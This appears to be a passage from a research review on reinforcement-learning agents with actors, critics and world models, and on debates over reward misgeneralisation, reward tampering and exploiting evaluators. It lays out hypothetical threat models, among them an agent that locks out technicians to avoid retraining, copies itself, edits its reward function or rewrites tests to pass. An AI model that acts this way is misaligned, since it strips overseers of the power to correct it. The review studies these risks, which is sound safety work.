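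*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the internals of an actor that had learned to find cheese. The researchers could redirect the agent towards a square of their choice by editing one of the network's channels. This edit scored 0.647 on average on a measure of how reliably the agent took the path to that square, and editing all 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the researchers had not found everything that guided the agent. The experiment shows that changing the actor can redirect such an agent at once, without changing a critic or a reward.

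For agents with world models, the closest recent evidence is *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark that changes the goal in environments often used to test such models. A model trained on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, performed poorly on Avoid-T, although avoiding the block requires only familiar movements. Several families of world models failed in this way when familiar states and actions appeared in unfamiliar combinations. These are mainly failures of prediction and representation, so a planner can choose poor actions even when it has the right new goal.

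A planner may also have a safeguard that CoinRun's agent lacked. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* discusses agents that propose a target and then estimate whether they can reach it, and argues that the estimator can reject some wrong targets. But the estimator also has to generalise, and a reachable target can still be wrong, like CoinRun's end wall. None of these studies repeats the permeable-wall test on an agent with an actor, a critic and a world model.

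### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In CoinRun, the agent pursued something that had been correlated with the reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should expect this in general. He claims that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal, and that reward is better understood as something that changes the agent's network than as a measure of how good an outcome is.

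Turner's example is a robot that puts trash in a can, after which a person presses a button to give it a reward. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button. A robot that already aims to clear away trash might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change that aim.

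In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume it explores enough to discover every source of reward, which real agents don't do. Turner accepts that capable agents might value reward as a secondary goal.

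Several researchers disputed this in replies to Turner's post. Paul Christiano argued that once an agent understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will favour it. Richard Ngo pointed out that with incomplete exploration, an agent could learn other goals before training converges. Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on how reward and task differ. An agent may never learn to prefer reward if the two differ only in rare cases, such as when it seizes control of its own reward. But if they differ slightly all the time, as when a human rater has predictable biases, training keeps giving an advantage to agents that aim for reward.

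### Planners that maximise predicted reward

In 2023, Turner added a note that the post is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He had also considered some model-based designs and thought the main lessons carried over, but he expected an agent's design to affect what it comes to value.

A planner that picks the future with the highest predicted reward is a harder case for Turner. He thinks an agent that can foresee how a tempting reward would change its later behaviour could avoid that reward. In a reply to his post, jacob_cannell argues that such an agent could also predict the reward, and would pursue it unless something else outweighed it. Seth Herd, answering the question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, similarly argues that capable model-based agents will maximise reward unless their designers carefully prevent it. He acknowledges that his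 answer rests on theory rather than experiments.

The objection is correct that such a planner pursues a form of reward, namely the output of the reward predictor. If the predictor has learned to expect reward from red lamps, the planner will look for them. It will also press a button if the predictor has learned that pressing it produces reward, even if no reward has strengthened the habit of pressing it.

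How far this applies depends on the agent. PlaNet ranks its plans entirely by predicted reward. TD-MPC2 ranks its plans mostly by the critic's value estimates, because the plans are so short that the critic supplies nearly all of a plan's score when rewards come steadily. Dreamer uses predicted rewards to train its actor, but the actor then chooses the actions, so Turner's argument about trained policies fits Dreamer better than PlaNet.

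Model-free and model-based agents are also less distinct than this debate suggests, because a model-free network, like the one trained on Sokoban, can learn something like planning.

### Planning for present or future reward

The phrase "maximise reward" is ambiguous when an agent can affect the reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the difference precise. Let Θₜ stand for the reward function in force at time t. An agent planning at time k can maximise either of these sums:

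Reward it will receive: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Reward by present standards: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over the future steps t > k. The first uses the reward function in force when the agent reaches each state Sₜ to score that state. The second uses the reward function in force now to score every future state.

Suppose R contains a switch that changes the reward function so that R always gives a reward of 10. A robot that plans for the reward it will receive values the right turn at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it goes right and presses the switch. A robot that uses the current reward function still values that turn at 3.6 and goes left.

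Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. The best behaviour depends on what the agent plans for:

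| The agent plans for | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Makes both objects pay, then collects both |
| Present reward, allowing for the effect of a new reward function on its later actions | Avoids the user and the two squares, and collects rocks |
| Present reward, ignoring that effect | Neither avoids the user nor uses the two squares, and ends up collecting diamonds |
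| The reward the designers intended, with the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

Using the present reward function removes the incentive to inflate the reward, but it can create an incentive to resist correction. An agent that ignores the effect of later changes to its reward function avoids both problems, provided that rewards depend only on the state of the world and that changing the reward function does not directly affect that state. If other agents could see the reward function and responded to it, for example, the agent might have a reason to change it. If the agent instead learns the intended reward, the designers must specify how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants, and the agent might seek information by unwelcome means, such as forceful questioning.

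The kind of critic may also matter. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may take into account the effect of later changes. Q-learning, which learns from the best available action, may ignore it.

Unlike Turner, Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent would have reason to do if it fully optimised a given objective, and they leave aside whether training produces an agent with that objective. They also note that most current agents are not capable of serious tampering.

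In the Dreamer series, if the recorded experience includes switch presses, an accurate reward predictor will predict a reward of 10 for R after a press, and imagined rollouts will train the actor to press the switch. Dreamer 4 keeps its reward predictor fixed while the actor trains in imagination. This alone doesn't make the agent judge plans by its current reward function, because a predictor that had already learned what the switch does would preserve the incentive to press. To remove that incentive, the predictor would have to score what is in the room by the original reward function, regardless of the reward the altered function would give.

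## The safety debate over more capable agents of this design

Today's agents with an actor, a critic and a world model mostly play games and control robots, so a wrong reward or value estimate usually only lowers their score. Researchers disagree about what the same faults would do in an agent that could plan in the real world as well as a person can. Much of the debate took place on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and it relies more on reasoning and analogy than on experiments.

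### Byrnes's account of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who specialises in this design, thinks that the human brain runs a variant of it that nobody has yet built in software. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch during life, such as the cortex, and parts that evolution mostly hardwired, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. He describes a decision like this:

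1. A "thought generator", roughly the cortex, produces a thought such as "I will go to the café". It combines the actor and the world model, because the thought includes both an action and its expected result.
2. Hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors assess the thought. One might predict a sweet taste, for example. Another, in a region called the striatum, guesses the thought's overall worth, which makes it the critic.
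3. Hardwired circuits receive all these predictions. They either accept the critic's guess or override it with a value of their own.
4. If the resulting value is high, the thought persists and can control behaviour. If it is very low, the brain drops the thought and generates another.

The resulting value also trains the critic and the thought generator. The hardwired circuits can override the critic's guess when the body's needs change. Suppose an animal has learned to expect something unpleasant from a very salty taste, and later becomes short of salt. The critic's guess is still negative, but another predictor signals that salt is coming, and the hardwired circuits give the thought a high value.

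Byrnes gives the example of a fish at a fork in a kelp forest. It is swimming left to its cave when it thinks of going right to a reef. If the new thought gets a higher value, the fish turns right. Otherwise, the old thought returns. Recordings from rats at a fork in a maze suggest that they imagine the two routes one after the other. The brain Byrnes describes is therefore more like the robot that looks ahead before it moves than like Dreamer, which follows its actor.

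Byrnes presents this account as his own beliefs, not as a consensus in neuroscience. The best evidence is for the critic's learning signal. When a light comes on three seconds before each food pellet, a mouse's dopamine cells come to respond to the light instead of the pellet, much as a TD error would. But these experiments involve animals and predictions a few seconds ahead, so it is an extrapolation to say that the same machinery evaluates a person's thoughts about careers or justice. Researchers also disagree about where in the brain the parts are. Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain's reward system, places the basal ganglia, including the striatum, in the actor, although he considers the difference one of terminology.

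The safety argument depends only on somebody building a capable planner with a learned critic, not on the details of the brain. Byrnes considers such a planner a natural extension of agents like MuZero.

### Why Byrnes expects harmful plans

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that plans with its world model, judges the plans with its critic, and continues to train both while in use. For two reasons, he expects its goals to differ from what its designers wanted.

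The reward function may be wrong, because designers have to express what they want in code. For instance, a reward for software that passes its tests also rewards an agent that rewrites the tests. Human feedback is expensive, and people can't always judge whether an action was right, let alone whether the agent did it for the right reason. Designers may also add rewards that help learning, such as a bonus for novelty, and the agent can come to treat these as goals too.

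The critic's evaluations may also differ from the reward function, even if the reward function is right. A punishment for lying and a punishment for getting caught lying may produce identical training data. The critic can also credit the wrong cause, as when someone mistakes the first symptoms of flu for love. And it evaluates concepts in the world model, including ones that no reward has covered, such as changing the agent's own reward function. Byrnes points out that many people avoid an addictive drug that their reward circuitry would rate highly if they took it. Some alcoholics take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, which brings their future rewards into line with their present values.

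The next step in the argument is from a wrong goal to a dangerous one. Byrnes relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent reasons to avoid being shut down, prevent changes to its goals and gain power. Suppose the charging point has moved to the square room, but the robot's critic still values the round room at 5 and the square room at 0. The robot's world model predicts that technicians are about to retrain it to go to the square room. A plan that accepts the retraining scores 0. A plan that locks the technicians out, then turns towards the round room, takes one extra step and scores 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, so a planner using this critic would choose it.

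The strongest reply is that developers can correct such faults as they appear, by changing the reward function or the training environment and training the agent again. One commenter suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities, in which case they would have the tools for alignment by the time agents became dangerous. Byrnes agrees that this cycle of correction works today and expects it to keep working for a while. But he objects that the critic's correction comes only after a plan has been carried out, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or to edit its reward function.

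CoinRun and similar experiments support the claim that what an agent learns can differ from its reward function. They don't test whether such an agent would resist correction, because the agents in them had no world model and couldn't predict that anyone would retrain them. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, partly because some very capable people have good values, but he says nobody yet knows how to write one.

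### Whether the optimisation moves into the model

Byrnes assumes that the critic determines what the agent pursues. In an exchange with him, a commenter argued that this might stop being true as agents become more capable. A simple critic is bad at judging abstract plans, while the world model can predict how well a plan will serve the agent's goals as represented in the model. If those predictions are consistently more accurate than the critic's own estimates, the critic could learn to output them instead. The agent would then pursue the goal represented in the world model, which could differ from the critic's values in new situations.

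Byrnes replied that the critic still scores every thought. He pictures it as something close to a weighted sum:

V(thought) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is how active concept i is in the thought, and wᵢ is a weight learned from past rewards. Suppose eating candy has a weight of 5 and getting up while tired has a weight of −1. Now consider the thought of picking the lock on a cabinet and eating the candy inside. If the model predicts that the plan will succeed, the thought activates the candy concept at 0.9, and the total is 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. If the model predicts failure, the activation might be 0.1, for a total of −0.5. The critic needs no information about locks, because the thought already includes the model's prediction.

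In these terms, the commenter's worry is that the concept "this plan serves my goals" could acquire such a large weight that other concepts hardly matter. Byrnes accepts that it could acquire a high weight, but only if thoughts that contain it have tended to lead to reward. Merely declaring a goal, such as that more shirts should have an odd number of buttons, would not make the critic value it. If a concept stops leading to reward, its weight falls, as when a depressed person puts on music they used to love, feels nothing and doesn't put it on again.

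The commenter accepted part of this, including that whether a habit of productive thinking kept its high value would depend on the goal it served. But the commenter thought that most long-range optimisation would happen through the model's estimates. For example, a person's feelings about saving 1,000 lives are not 1,000 times as strong as their feelings about saving one, so anyone who acts on the difference must be relying on explicit reasoning. The two positions are partly compatible, since the critic can determine which outcomes count while the model works out nearly everything else. They differ most about unfamiliar situations, where the model's representation of the agent's goals could change while the critic still gave it a high weight, before any reward had arrived to correct it.

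The commenter also raised a more extreme possibility, that the model contains a hidden planner with its own goals, which makes plans to fool the critic. Byrnes considers this unlikely because designers would build the model to search for good descriptions of the world, not for arbitrary programs, and because reinventing a planner inside it would be very inefficient when the agent already has one. The Sokoban network DRC shows that planning can develop in a network that nobody designed to plan. But DRC had no other planner, so it doesn't contradict his point about inefficiency, and its plans served the task it was trained on.

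### Turner's case against maximising an evaluation

Alex Turner, who argued that trained agents do not pursue reward, also opposes designing an actor whose only aim is to find the plan that an evaluator, or "grader", rates highest. He examined this design with Garrett Baker. If the designers want diamonds and the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor seeks high estimates, not diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator misjudges. This can happen even if the evaluator is only a calculation inside the agent, with no hardware to tamper with.

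Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants plans that his model of his mother would rate as hard work. Both behave well at first. As the second child gets smarter, he discovers what else raises the rating, and eventually finds a plan that gets an enormous rating but involves no work.

The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the evaluator and scores higher than every plan that doesn't. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of choosing such a plan. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

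In experiments, actors have learned to exploit flaws in their world models, and researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat superhuman Go programs by finding their weaknesses. But Go programs that search more are harder to exploit, so more search can also help protect an agent from an outside opponent.

Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds directly. It may compare a few plans and choose the one that seems best, but it doesn't set out to find its own mistakes and would prefer to avoid them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that instilling the right values is also difficult. If designers accidentally reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures and pursue them just as hard. Shah also pointed out that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. The two later agreed that they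 differed mainly over how much effort it would take to make each design safe.

Other critics doubted that designers could avoid the problem by giving up maximisation. Wei Dai argued that an agent that searches less might lose to a competitor that searches more, and that people fall for scams and invent harmful ideologies even though they don't consider every possible plan. Turner answered that an exhaustive search wastes effort, because the agent must also defend its evaluator against the bad plans it finds.

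Designers could instead limit how hard the agent optimises. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists papers on two such designs. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks the plans that some trusted source would produce and picks at random from the best fraction q. If one in a million of these plans would fool the evaluator and q is 1%, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 0.000001/0.01, or 1 in 10,000, however many plans the agent considers. Over 10,000 decisions, though, the chance of choosing one at least once could reach 63%. Turner objects that nobody knows which source of plans to trust or where to set the threshold.

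Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case among the world models it finds plausible. If only one of several models overrates R, the agent ignores that model's estimate and turns left. Like other ensemble methods, this fails if all the models share the error.

How the agent uses the evaluator also matters. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that directly supplies its training signal than one largely unrelated to its goal, such as a tool for inspecting its internals. By this argument, an actor-critic agent is more likely to exploit its critic, because the actor learns from the critic's estimates. But existing agents already restrict their choice of actions in ways that resemble a quantilizer. MuZero's search concentrates on moves that its actor considers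 likely, and Dreamer 4 penalises its actor for departing from human play.

### The critic as a place to edit values

Herd sees the critic as an opportunity because, if one network determines how much an agent values each outcome, designers could read and change the agent's values there. He imagines prompting a trained agent to think about helping people get what they want, then strengthening the connections to the critic from whichever concepts are active. This would spare designers from rewarding thousands of actions and guessing what the agent had learned.

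He acknowledges that this would leave much of the problem unsolved, since designers would still have to decide what the agent should value, find the right concepts, and worry about later changes. Finding the right concepts could be hard even with the simple weighted sum. For example, the thought of helping someone might activate "a person is better off" at 1 and "people praise me" at 0.5. If the edit raises each weight by four times the concept's activation, the weights rise by 4 and 2, so a plan that wins praise without helping anyone also becomes more attractive.

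A commenter objected that the critic doesn't contain all of a person's values. Heroin would strongly excite the reward system of someone who took it, yet most people don't want it. The commenter thought this attitude comes from the person's history and is stored in the actor. Herd agreed that the actor controls much of our behaviour, but replied that the critic trained it and also supplies the estimates we use when considering a plan's consequences. He expects the relevant information to be in both the actor and the critic.

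Editing an artificial agent's critic changes its next action only if the agent consults the critic before it acts. Further training on the same rewards undoes the edit, so the change would last only if the designers also changed the reward function or stopped training the critic.

Another commenter doubted that a critic could safely assign value to any concept, because an agent might then reward itself by imagining pleasant things. Herd thinks real rewards would limit this. An animal that daydreams about food all afternoon will still be hungry, and its critic will learn that daydreams don't lead to meals.

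### LeCun's built-in costs

Yann LeCun's blueprint relies on a fixed intrinsic cost to control the agent, and LeCun claims that such an agent would be "controllable and steerable". Byrnes, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that this may be possible, but only if somebody solves the hard technical problem of what the intrinsic cost should be. The agent's training can't change a fixed cost, but that cost could still be the wrong one. The trainable critic could also diverge from the fixed cost, as other critics diverge from reward.

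A good cost function is hard to specify even for a simple task. V-JEPA 2, the robot system from LeCun and colleagues, for example, measures cost as the distance to a picture of the desired result, so holding a print of that picture in front of the camera could in principle score as well as moving the object.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* answers Byrnes point by point and suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet his criticism. The proposal has no working system, and its author also recommends the exercise as practice for finding flaws in safety plans written by AI. LeCun has said that alignment will be manageable and easier than many people claim, but that any such claim is speculation until a design for human-level AI exists. He compares AI safety to aviation safety, where engineers make a machine reliable by testing and improving it, and he has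 argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, because power would be useful to the agent for other goals. Like the reply that developers can fix faults as they find them, the aviation comparison fails when the agent's plan prevents the repair.

### How far this applies to language-model agents

Byrnes distinguishes his subject from language models. He assumes that programmers can identify separate data structures for the world model and the critic, whereas a typical language-model agent relies mostly on one network. He has also argued that language models get most of their behaviour from imitating human text and some from reinforcement learning, and that they usually don't continue to learn while in use. This distinction weakens as developers train language models with more reinforcement learning.

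His argument about wrong reward functions applies most directly, since an agent that writes software can learn to cheat on tests whether or not it has a critic. The part about a faulty critic applies less directly, because GRPO doesn't use a critic and a model trained with PPO doesn't need its critic to write answers after training. Herd's method would therefore often have no critic to edit, and designers would have to change the main network instead. LeCun's claim concerns a different architecture.

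The question of where optimisation happens is harder to avoid with agents built on language models. If such an agent plans, much of the planning happens in the same network that predicts the world, so Byrnes's argument that a separate planner makes a hidden one unnecessary no longer applies. Turner's argument applies to any agent that writes many candidate answers and returns the one a learned evaluator scores highest. An agent that writes a single answer does no such search at run time, but training against the same evaluator may already have taught it to exploit the evaluator's errors.

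### Experiments that could settle parts of the dispute

Small agents could already test several of these claims.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A planner with a wrong critic will resist correction | Let a maze robot block its own retraining, without ever rewarding it for doing so | It blocks retraining more often when its critic is wrong |
| The critic comes to defer to the model | Give the model an output that predicts success at the agent's goal, then alter that output in unfamiliar tasks | The critic's score follows the altered output, even where rewards would contradict it |
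| More search finds more of the evaluator's mistakes | Keep the critic fixed and increase the number of plans, with and without a quantilizer | Scores rise while real returns fall, and the quantilizer reduces the gap |
| Designers can edit values in the critic | Raise the critic's value for one object, in an agent that plans and in one that follows its actor | The planner pursues the object in new mazes, and the change survives further training |
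| A fixed cost keeps the agent under control | Train a critic on a fixed cost, then repeat CoinRun's permeable-wall test with a planner | The planner passes the wall and looks for the coin |

The experiment on search would be the easiest, because TD-MPC2 already lets researchers change the number of plans. The experiment on resisting correction would be the hardest, because the robot's model would have to predict how retraining would change the robot's own later behaviour, whereas the models in Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2 predict only what happens in the environment. If the robot never blocked its retraining, researchers would also have to check that its model had correctly predicted the effects of retraining.
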